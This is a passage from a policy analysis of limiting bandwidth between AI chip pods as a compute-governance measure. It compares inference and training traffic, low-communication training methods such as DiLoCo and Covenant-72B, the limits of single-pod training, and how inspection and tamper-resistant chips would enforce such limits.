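Pipeline parallelism needs a separate check because it sends intermediate results instead of gradients. The 16,384 numbers that Llama passes on for each token take up about 15,000 times as much space as the token. This ratio is only a hundredth of the one for gradients.

An owner could claim to run inference on 128 pods but actually connect them in a chain to train one very deep model. To reduce traffic, the owner could make the model narrow, with only 5,000 numbers per token, or 10 KB. At 125 KB/s, the chain could process 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression, it could process 1,250 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

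The comparison exaggerates the effect of the limit, because a larger model would process fewer tokens on the same chips even without it. For a model with ten times Llama's parameters, the limit itself would cause a slowdown of about 200-fold, not 2,000-fold. That is still prohibitive, but the margin is likely to shrink as models grow, because the data passed between layers grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

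### Faster inference narrows the gap

The estimate of 85 KB/s is now too low for many models. A mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token than Llama 3 405B, so the same chips can process many more tokens per second. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a server with eight H100s processed 52,300 input tokens per second when running a DeepSeek model. At that rate, a pod of 128 H100s could take in 1.8 MB/s of text, 14 times the 1 Mb/s limit.

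New chips raise the requirement further. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 15,868 for the B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. A pod of 128 B300s running at that peak would need about 4.3 MB/s for input and output combined. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that four 72-chip racks running the same model together produced 2.49 million tokens per second, or about 1.3 MB/s per rack.

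Average traffic is much lower than these peaks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* divides Google's 480 trillion tokens per month evenly across its roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which gives about 6,000 tokens per second, or 20 KB/s, for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s. The essay suggests a limit of 100 KB/s. But Google presumably uses many of its chips for other work, and a limit based on the average would slow the busiest racks.

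Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip group running DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 MB/s of outside bandwidth, and that training the same model needs roughly 100,000 times as much. If better training methods cut the training requirement by a factor of 10,000, training would need only about ten times as much bandwidth as running the model. A limit that let text through at full speed would then slow training about tenfold, which a determined government might accept.

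Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s, to be relaxed for owners who can show that their inference needs more. Even the top of that range, 1.25 MB/s, is slightly below their estimate for a busy 72-chip group. They also tested limits on two servers with two A100s each. Training small models produced 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic between the servers, while text inference produced about 10 KB/s. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep the training from finishing in a reasonable time. The test confirms that there is a gap between training and inference traffic, but because the models fit on one or two chips, it provides little evidence of the gap's size in a large data centre.

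Some inference needs fast connections between groups as well. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) recommends ordinary network capacity for requests with short inputs. It recommends extra bandwidth between sites for some long inputs and for agents that work through a task in many steps. Under a strict outside limit, an owner would have to keep such work within one pod or repeat some of the computation.

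### What training costs at different speeds

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who trains a model for up to about two years on many small, separate groups of chips, each with at most the arithmetic speed of 16 H100s. The table shows the cheapest hardware that achieves the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster, which is about a quarter of the total used to train Llama 3 405B.

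| Outside speed per group | Groups needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Slowing the connection from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s raises the cost less than threefold. Slowing it from 30 to 10 Mb/s raises the cost more than twentyfold, because the cheapest solution is then to split each copy of the model between groups. In this simulation, a limit has to be well below 100 Mb/s to be a serious obstacle.

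The figures would differ for pods of 128 chips, which have more memory and compute faster between exchanges. Rahman also extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The steep rise at low speeds is more credible than any particular figure.

For a modern 128-chip pod, 10 Mb/s would be too slow to serve text at peak load, while 30 Mb/s might be just enough. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a limit that slows some inference and one that leaves training affordable.

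### Images and video

Generating images makes this choice harder. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, a cluster with four A100s generated one image every two seconds, and traffic peaked at about 700 KB/s, below their 1 MB/s limit. A pod with 32 times as many chips, each working at the same rate, would reach 22 MB/s. A limit high enough for this pod would not slow the improved training method, which needs only 13.1 MB/s.

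Those figures imply about 1.4 MB per image. At 125 KB/s, a pod would need 11 seconds to send one image, and users would have to share that capacity. Video files are larger, but generating them takes so much computation that the video test produced less traffic than the image test. As chips get faster, they will produce more images and video per second.

Large inputs are easier to accommodate than large outputs, because a pod that caps only outgoing data could receive photographs at high speed and return text. A regulator could reserve certain pods for generating images, give them a higher limit, and inspect them more closely. Compressing the images would also help, but it would reduce their quality somewhat.

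Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* instead sets a limit high enough for images, allowing each rack of 72 GB200 chips 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction. The start-up estimates that a busy rack needs 5 to 6 MB/s for text, including internet protocol overhead, and 30 to 60 MB/s for inputs with many images.

This limit is 1,000 times as high as 1 Mb/s, so Lucid adds two other obstacles. One is memory. Training takes about 8 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one copy of a model with 60 trillion parameters, which Lucid assumes is ten times the size of current frontier models, would need at least 36 racks. The other is a router that sends each request to a random rack, so that racks holding successive parts of a model can't easily reach each other. Lucid estimates that the combination would make such a training run at least 350 times less efficient.

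Lucid has a commercial interest in the design, has not yet built it, and used an AI research tool to produce the estimate. The design also does little to limit the training of smaller models. A GB200 rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, enough to train a model with roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters. Each rack could easily hold a complete copy of Llama 3 405B and exchange compressed results at 13.1 MB/s, a tenth of the permitted speed, though the owner would still have to get the results past the random router.

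### What one pod can train alone

Even if the outside limit worked perfectly, the owner could still train a model inside a single pod. The time this takes is

T = C ÷ (N × F × u),

where C is the number of operations in the training run, N the number of chips, F each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice.

For Llama 3 405B, C is 3.8 × 10²⁵. With 128 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 24 years. DeepSeek-V3 needed far less computation, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, so the same pod could train it in about two years. (DeepSeek's own count, 3.7 × 10²⁴, makes it 2.3 years.)

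Whether two years is too long depends on how fast the rest of the field is moving. If chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started a long run earlier. Rahman calculates the longest sensible run as 1/(h + s + i) years, where h, s and i are the continuous growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At current rates, this is about four and a half months, in which 128 H100s could perform 6 × 10²³ operations. If a strict international agreement slowed all three, Rahman estimates it would be 740 days, just about long enough for the pod to train DeepSeek-V3.

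### How progress weakens a fixed cap

The next table repeats the calculation for newer chips, keeping the cap at 128 chips and utilisation at 40 per cent. The GB200 speed comes from Rahman's figure for a full rack, and the Rubin speed is Nvidia's rating for training with very low-precision numbers.

| 128 chips | Peak speed of the pod (quadrillion operations per second) | Time for Llama 3 405B | Time for DeepSeek-V3 |
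|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 127 | 24 years | 2.1 years |
| GB200, 16-bit | 288 | 10 years | 11 months |
| Rubin, very low precision | 4,480 | 8 months | 3 weeks |

The Rubin row is optimistic. DeepSeek achieved only 22 per cent of its chips' peak speed for 8-bit numbers, and at half the assumed utilisation both times would double, to 16 months and six weeks. Developers may also need numbers with more bits for some of the calculations. Even so, a cap that put training Llama 3 405B out of reach with H100s would allow it with Rubins. To hold a Rubin pod to the H100 pod's speed in the table, a regulator would have to limit it to fewer than four chips, whereas Nvidia builds Rubin racks with 72.

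A regulator could count arithmetic speed instead of chips. Rahman discusses a proposed international agreement that does this, requiring registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. This threshold doesn't loosen as chips get faster, but Rahman notes that it ignores memory. Fifty A100s have about the same arithmetic speed as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they can train a larger model. Rahman therefore recommends a second threshold of 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

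Neither threshold accounts for better algorithms. Rahman cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. With the original methods, 128 H100s would need 24 years to match Llama 3 405B. If that trend continued, the same chips would need eight years with methods one year newer, and less than one year with methods three years newer.

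Five of the eight detailed proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU* would restrict bandwidth or latency. They call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For a perfectly isolated pod, this is the amount of computation it can perform before someone intervenes. A pod of 128 H100s can perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The international agreement Rahman discusses would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which this pod would exceed in less than eight months. A pod with the Rubin settings above would exceed the limit in about a week.

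A fixed cap is better at keeping a buyer behind the frontier than at keeping a particular capability out of reach. Lucid's example of a frontier run is 10²⁷ operations, and 128 Rubins would take almost 18 years to complete it, even at the optimistic speed in the table. If the aim is to stop anyone from training a model above a certain level of danger, the regulator has to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve, but it can't do this for permanent groups already sold.

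### Limits aimed at running large models

A regulator might also want to prevent an owner from running the largest models, including those trained elsewhere. The pods would then have to be much smaller. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, which is too little for Llama 3 405B at one byte per parameter. If the owner split the model between two such pods, about 33 KB of intermediate results would have to cross the boundary for each token. At 125 KB/s, the two pods could generate fewer than four tokens per second for all their users combined.

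This restriction is hard to maintain. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks Llama to about 203 GB, so it fits on four H100s, with some loss of precision. Newer chips also tend to have more memory. SemiAnalysis lists 288 GB for each GB300, compared with 192 GB for the GB200. Four GB300s could hold Llama at two bytes per parameter, or the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at half a byte each.

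Small pods would make permitted work less efficient too. An owner can often serve more users per chip by spreading a large model over dozens of chips. A small model processing a very long document can need as much memory as a large model answering a short question, so a cap low enough to exclude the large model might also rule out the long document.

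## Training methods that need little communication between groups

The main technical threat to a limit on chip links is software that can train a shared model with far less traffic than ordinary data parallelism needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that less frequent exchanges and compression could each cut traffic 100-fold, which would bring the requirement for Llama 3 405B down to 13.1 MB/s per pod. The evidence in 2024 came from separate, mostly small experiments, but developers have since combined the two methods in much larger runs.

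### Training alone for many steps

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, built it on an older technique called federated averaging. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps, each on different data. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The groups average these differences:

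Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

Here M is the number of groups, θ is the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θₘ is the parameters of group m at the end. A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared model, from which all the groups start the next round. This optimiser has momentum, meaning that each update includes part of the earlier ones, and it produces much better models than averaging the groups' parameters.

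In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters, exchanging updates only once every 500 steps. The model performed as well as one trained the ordinary way. OpenDiLoCo, a 2024 follow-up, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its results were slightly worse than with ordinary training when the groups exchanged updates every 125 steps, and worse still when they did so every 500.

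If the exchange runs in the background while the chips keep computing, each group has to send

B = N × b ÷ (8 × c × H × t)

bytes per second, where N is the number of parameters, b the bits per parameter, c any further compression, H the number of steps between exchanges and t the seconds per step. It has to receive the same amount if a central server averages the updates.

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, is a convenient example. Its groups exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes, with no further compression:

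B = 10 billion × 8 ÷ (8 × 2,280 s) ≈ 4.4 MB/s

Exchanging 32-bit numbers after every step would have required 400 times as much bandwidth, or 1.75 GB/s. By the same formula, faster pods need faster links, because t shrinks while the update stays the same size.

According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), INTELLECT-1 stopped training for an average of 8.3 minutes per exchange when its network was at its largest, so the chips computed only 82 per cent of the time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addresses this problem by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times while training continues. This also avoids a burst of traffic at the end of each round. Together with 4-bit numbers, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

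Google's next version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also removes the need for groups to wait for each other. It divides the model into 24 fragments, and the groups exchange one per step. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, merges them and sends the result back. Google simulated training a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centres, with one-second steps, and calculated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 Gb/s, while the new method needed 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit numbers. With five-second steps, the last figure fell to 0.17 Gb/s.

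### What the savings cost in quality

Google also trained real models with eight groups and compared them with ordinary training on the same data. The table shows average scores on standard tests.

| Parameters | Text, ordinary | Text, eight groups | Images, ordinary | Images, eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 52.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

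The losses are small, and on text they disappear in the larger models. Using more groups risks a larger loss. With 16 groups, a model with 2 billion parameters kept its text score, but its image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Google expects larger models and more training data to reduce the loss.

The most useful estimate of this loss of efficiency comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to get the same model. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the computation needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 groups would need six times as much as one group, and the 128 pods of a run the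 size of Meta's would need about 2.6 times as much. That is expensive, but a government that badly wanted the model could afford it. These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since Google's largest test had only 16 groups.

### Compressing each exchange

Developers compress updates mainly by storing each number in fewer bits or by sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest. In both cases, a technique called error feedback limits the harm to training. Each group records what it left out and adds it to the next update. Small changes then accumulate until they are large enough to send.

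CocktailSGD (2023) combined several of these techniques to compress gradients 117-fold without harming the result. This was in fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, and the paper left open whether training from scratch would work with as much compression.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training can work with little communication between groups. Lidin and colleagues describe the training of this 72-billion-parameter model as the largest collaborative run over the internet. They divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each change's value and 12 bits for its position. This compressed each block 146-fold, from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits. The groups also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, which reduced total communication about 4,400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients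 after every step, or 2,200-fold compared with 16-bit gradients.

By the formula, each group had to send about 1.6 MB/s:

B = 72 billion × 32 ÷ (8 × 146 × 30 × 40 s) ≈ 1.6 MB/s

Incoming traffic is harder to keep low, because each group downloaded every other group's update and the total grew with the number of groups. With 20 groups, each one received about 37 GB per round, or 31 MB/s if spread over the 20 minutes of training. A central server could average the updates first, but the groups select different parameters, so the average would be much less sparse than each update and would need compressing again. A rule that capped only outgoing data would leave these downloads unrestricted.

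Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds per 20-minute round, with each node limited to 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a group's update is almost 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, and downloading the updates from 19 other groups at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes. The speeds may apply to each chip rather than to each group of eight. If so, the run is weaker evidence that training works over slow connections than it first appears, although the compression is not in doubt.

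It is uncertain how much further updates can be compressed. In Google's tests on a model with 2 billion parameters, reducing updates from 16 bits to 4 hardly changed the result, but 2 bits raised the model's error by 32 per cent and 1 bit by 83 per cent. Covenant-72B worked with 2 bits, probably because of its error feedback, and Google notes that it did not explore more advanced schemes. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over long fibre links and found that 1 bit per value was enough early in training for a language model with 70 million parameters, while a tiny model trained until it stopped improving needed 5 bits. Reddy could not determine how many bits a language model needs late in training, when the remaining improvements are small and easy to lose.

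### Splitting the layers between groups

In DiLoCo, each group needs enough memory for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each group only some of the layers, but the groups must then pass on intermediate results for every token. The traffic at each boundary between groups is

B = r × d × b ÷ (8 × c)

bytes per second in each direction, where r is the number of tokens per second, d the number of values per token, b the bits per value and c the compression.

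Suppose two pods of 128 H100s each hold half of Llama 3 405B. At the speed per GPU that Meta achieved in training, they would process about 42,000 tokens per second. Each token requires sending 16,384 two-byte values, so the link between the pods would carry 1.4 GB/s each way, or 14 MB/s after 100-fold compression. This is almost the same as Scher and Thiergart's figure for data parallelism. But a longer chain of pods processes more tokens per second, and every token crosses every link, so with ten pods each link would carry 69 MB/s each way, even after compression.

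Compressing intermediate results a hundredfold is realistic for some models. The start-up Pluralis Research restricts these results to a small set of patterns, so that a few numbers can describe a long list of values. Epoch AI reports savings of up to 100-fold and says that a model with 8 billion parameters has been trained this way. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run that used the same technique to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

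Pipeline methods also become more attractive as models grow. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the computation, so chips of the same speed need only half the bandwidth. SWARM, a pipeline method from 2023, used its chips efficiently when training models with about 1 billion parameters over 500 Mb/s links.

Even context parallelism, which divides a long text among groups, can work over slow links. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model and texts of 132,000 tokens. Without compression, training over 300 Mb/s links was more than 20 times slower than over a 100 Gb/s network and would have taken over 150 days. With compression, the model trained over the slow links was at least as good as one trained on the fast network.

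### The largest runs between distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that split a training run across several of their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies have trained much larger models than the communities have, but using fast links. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

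Epoch AI also worked out what it would take to train a model with 72 trillion parameters at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would form a ring of 4,800 kilometres, which signals could travel round in 24 milliseconds. Neighbouring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second to exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second. That bandwidth is 6 billion times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest as a limit for a pod. The network would still cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

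Such a run would show that distance is no obstacle to frontier training. A link limit could still be useful, because the run depends on the bandwidth that the limit would remove.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a more relevant test, in which Google used the method of that name to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 Gb/s, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. Google's engineers had made no effort to reserve bandwidth for the conventional method, and they call the comparison somewhat contrived. But the new method ran about as fast between regions as inside one data centre.

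Training runs over the public internet are closest to what an owner of restricted pods would have to do. In one such run, Covenant-72B, each group had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and an average of 17 groups contributed to each round. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is an eightieth of the operations used to train Llama 3 405B and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which the institute treated as a frontier model at the end of 2025.

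Covenant-72B compares well with older models of similar size. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3. The models also differed in their training data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the slow links, and better data could have hidden a drop in performance.

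Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It does not expect bandwidth to be the obstacle.

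A state that owns 16,000 chips in separate pods already has the computing power that internet projects lack. The thousandfold gap between Covenant-72B and the frontier is therefore weak evidence of what such a state could do under a link limit.

The methods are also likely to keep improving whether or not any government limits links. Google, for example, developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to keep training going when chips fail. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight independent groups spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work. The figure for ordinary training was 58 per cent, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

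### How strict a limit would have to be

For comparison with the savings in these runs, the table shows how much a developer would have to reduce traffic under different limits to train Llama 3 405B at full speed in pods of 128 H100s. The reductions are relative to exchanging 16-bit gradients after every step.

| Outside limit per pod | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 131-fold |
| 1 Gb/s | 1,050-fold |
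| 10 Mb/s | 105,000-fold |
| 1 Mb/s | 1,050,000-fold |

INTELLECT-1 reduced traffic 200-fold by this measure, and Covenant-72B reduced it 2,200-fold. The US export bureau's example threshold of 1 GB/s would therefore no longer stop such a run. A threshold of 1 Gb/s would not stop it either, if the method worked as well with 128 pods as it did with 17 groups and the pods could handle the incoming updates.

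With Covenant-72B's savings in communication, Llama 3 405B would need about 60 MB/s (480 Mb/s) per pod. A limit of 1 Mb/s, however, would make the run take 480 times as long. Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of every 30 would reduce the slowdown to about 29-fold, but DiLoCo has worked with such long intervals only on small models, and OpenDiLoCo's model lost quality even at 1.1 billion parameters.

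### When most of the work is inference

A developer can also get around a link limit by making reinforcement learning a larger part of the training run. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the output is text, so a pod under a link limit can produce them at full speed.

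Prime Intellect demonstrated the division of labour by training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using more than 800 computers around the world. The computers that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. Prime Intellect deliberately raised this ratio by discarding groups of attempts that contained nothing to learn from, so it does not represent reinforcement learning in general. Epoch AI notes that generating text also tends to occupy chips for longer than updating the model does, because it depends on memory speed.

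The effect on a cluster cap can be large. Suppose one pod makes all the updates and other pods generate the text. If inference accounts for a share s of the run's computation, and the updating pod can perform C operations, the whole run can reach

C ÷ (1 − s)

operations. A pod of 128 H100s can perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. With INTELLECT-2's ratio, s is 0.8 and the total is 8 × 10²⁴. If s were 0.99, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶, four times as much as for Llama 3 405B, although the owner would need at least 99 pods to generate the text.

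A strict limit still hinders reinforcement learning somewhat, because the pods that generate attempts need regular copies of the updated model. They can work with a version that is a few steps old, so they can tolerate a short delay but not a long one. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of INTELLECT-2 is 64 gigabytes and would take six days to enter a pod at 1 Mb/s. An owner could try to shorten this by sending only compressed changes. If the rule limited only outgoing data, the owner would not need to, because the new model could come in at full speed and the generated text would easily fit through the slow outgoing connection.

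Synthetic data generation is even harder to restrict. A finished model writes or improves text, and a developer later trains another model on it. The first model does not change, so each pod needs to load it only once. Scher and Thiergart recognise this as a loophole. They write that link limits might not slow training much if most of the computation went into generating such data. The rest of the training would still have to fit inside a pod or cross the slow links.

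### Whether the gap will last

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect limits on links to lose their value. They cite Streaming DiLoCo's hundredfold reduction in bandwidth as evidence against the core premise that slow links hold back large training runs. They call the long-term usefulness of fixed sets "increasingly questionable". Scher and Thiergart also expect training to need less bandwidth over time, and would adjust the limits to match. But they think it unlikely that better methods will close the gap between the bandwidth needed to send gradients and that needed to send text.

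For training from scratch, the evidence so far favours Scher and Thiergart, provided the limit is strict. A hundredfold saving in communication would not close a gap of more than a millionfold, and even with Covenant-72B's methods, training Llama 3 405B would need far more than 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token of text but expect that compression could bring this below one bit, which would let a regulator lower the limit without slowing inference.

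But the margin is much smaller for newer models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated that training DeepSeek-R1 needs roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as running it. Covenant-72B's 2,200-fold saving would lower that ratio to about 45, and another tenfold saving would lower it to less than 5. Al Ramiah and colleagues could then be right about training from scratch too, even if gradients never became as small as text.

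One recommendation is to use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation. The growth of inference supports this recommendation because it weakens a link limit even if compression does not improve. Counting computation jointly across pods would include the inference that produces training data, which link limits cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

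## Enforcement and the cost to ordinary users

A limit on links works only while nobody adds a faster connection. If the limit is in external network equipment, inspectors have to make sure that nobody changes the data centre after they approve it. If the limit is built into the chips, it has to withstand tampering by an owner who keeps them in a private building and can spend years looking for a weakness.

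### Inspecting a data centre

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors start by counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras, so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Random visits and camera footage would then show whether the operator had reset a switch or moved a cable. Inspectors would also have to monitor the supply chain for network equipment, because someone could alter a slow cable to carry more data.

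A pod might also have a hidden radio link. Scher and Thiergart point out that 500 Mb/s (62.5 MB/s), about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a training run. That is almost five times what a pod of 128 H100s would need to train Llama 3 405B with infrequent, compressed exchanges. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but inspectors would still have to trace the wiring to find hidden cables.

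None of this helps if the owner trains on chips that the inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart think it is more reliable to track chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. A state could also spread a training run over many small sites, so inspectors might have to monitor places with only a few thousand chips. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could reveal things that cameras miss.

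Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today but labour-intensive. It also requires governments to let foreigners into sensitive buildings. To make inspection easier, Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres on military sites or mixing AI chips with other computing equipment. An operator that keeps both in one hall might have to separate them.

### Securing the chips

A chip with a built-in limit has to protect its private key and its firmware. Anyone who copied the key could make another device pass for a member of the pod, and anyone who replaced the firmware could turn off the check. According to CNAS, Nvidia's data-centre chips already verify their firmware and block a return to older versions, but these protections probably would not stop an attacker with physical access.

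Manufacturers could add a sealed enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens it. A simpler seal would only leave evidence of tampering. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends building up protection in stages. Firmware updates could come first, then chips that reveal whether someone has tampered with them, and eventually chips secure enough to make inspections less necessary. Chips that only reveal tampering still need occasional inspections, so they would suit an agreement between governments better than sales to a buyer who refuses inspections.

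Ansari argues that chip security can be useful without being perfect. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating the attack on thousands of chips would be too expensive. The bigger danger is that a state could insert a weakness into every chip during design or manufacturing.

The argument about cost is weaker for link limits than for most other controls. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could relay the averaged gradients between pods. Suppose an owner has 128 pods of 128 H100s. Ordinary data parallelism needs 131 GB/s per pod, and each chip's network card carries 50 GB/s, so three compromised chips per pod would be enough, or 384 of the 16,384 chips (2.3 per cent). With infrequent, compressed exchanges, one per pod would be enough. To evade a limit on each chip's total computation, the owner would have to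 compromise every chip.

### Abandoning the limit

If a state abandoned an external limit by resetting its switches, cameras would alert other governments but not stop the work. Scher and Thiergart cite the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example of domestic priorities changing, and they accept that an agreement intended to last decades would need a more permanent limit.

Built-in limits are harder to abandon, at least for a buyer, who would have to break the chips' security or replace the chips with unrestricted ones. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that even these limits would last through years of open defiance, since a state could develop its own chips. The country that designs the chips can abandon the limits more easily, by telling its manufacturers to omit them from the next generation. Built-in limits therefore constrain buyers more than producers, and Ansari expects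 importing countries to resist controls that give producers this kind of leverage.

### Chips already in use

New chips take years to displace old ones. CNAS estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to make chips secure enough for built-in controls. Ansari cites a further four years for such chips to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and allow two to five years for both steps. They think adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years.

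Part of the difference may come from assumptions about growth. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the limit, older chips would provide only a sixteenth of the total after four years.

For a limit on training, however, the number of old chips matters more than their share. Google alone has computing power equal to an estimated 3 million H100s, enough for about 180 clusters like the one that trained Llama 3 405B. Adding restricted chips elsewhere would not make these less capable. Owners are also unlikely to scrap them soon, since CNAS (2026) describes a shortage of AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that manufacturers are still adding to the stock of chips that lack any mechanism.

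A regulator could limit existing chips with external equipment while manufacturers built limits into new ones. But every year of delay gives low-communication training methods more time to improve. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) says that training across separate sites has already "matured rapidly since 2023".

### Why the feasibility ratings differ

The table compares published judgments. Several of them cover secure chips in general, because few researchers have assessed a built-in link limit separately.

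| Source | External equipment | Built into chips |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Not assessed | 18 months to 4 years for secure chips in general |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | High feasibility, under two years | 2 to 5 years for more secure chips in general, including replacement of the stock |
| O'Gara and colleagues, 2025 | No rating, but they favour methods that work with existing chips | No rating, but several years if chips need major changes |
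| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Relatively quick | Several years of research |
| Ansari, April 2026 | Near-term | Speculative |

Scher and Thiergart use "high" and Ansari uses "speculative" to describe different versions of the limit. They largely agree on external equipment, since by "near-term" Ansari means the work requires engineering but no fundamental research.

They also use different standards. Ansari rates the most advanced publicly documented version and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are determined to make the limit work and will admit inspectors. Their two-year figure covers the technology but not the negotiations, and they expect that inspectors can rule out hidden links but do not demonstrate it.

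The rating "speculative" seems too harsh for the built-in version. Ansari uses the word for ideas with no clear path to a working product, but chips already have secure keys and encrypted links. Off-switches inside chips are also untested, yet they get the better rating of "requires R&D".

The circuit that slows data between chips may be easier to build than to protect from tampering. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated ways to slow a chip by restricting its internal memory. Their designs needed fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), a negligible number on a modern chip. They did not study links between chips, and they assumed that an attacker could not alter the hardware, which a built-in link limit would have to ensure.

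### Serving large models from small pods

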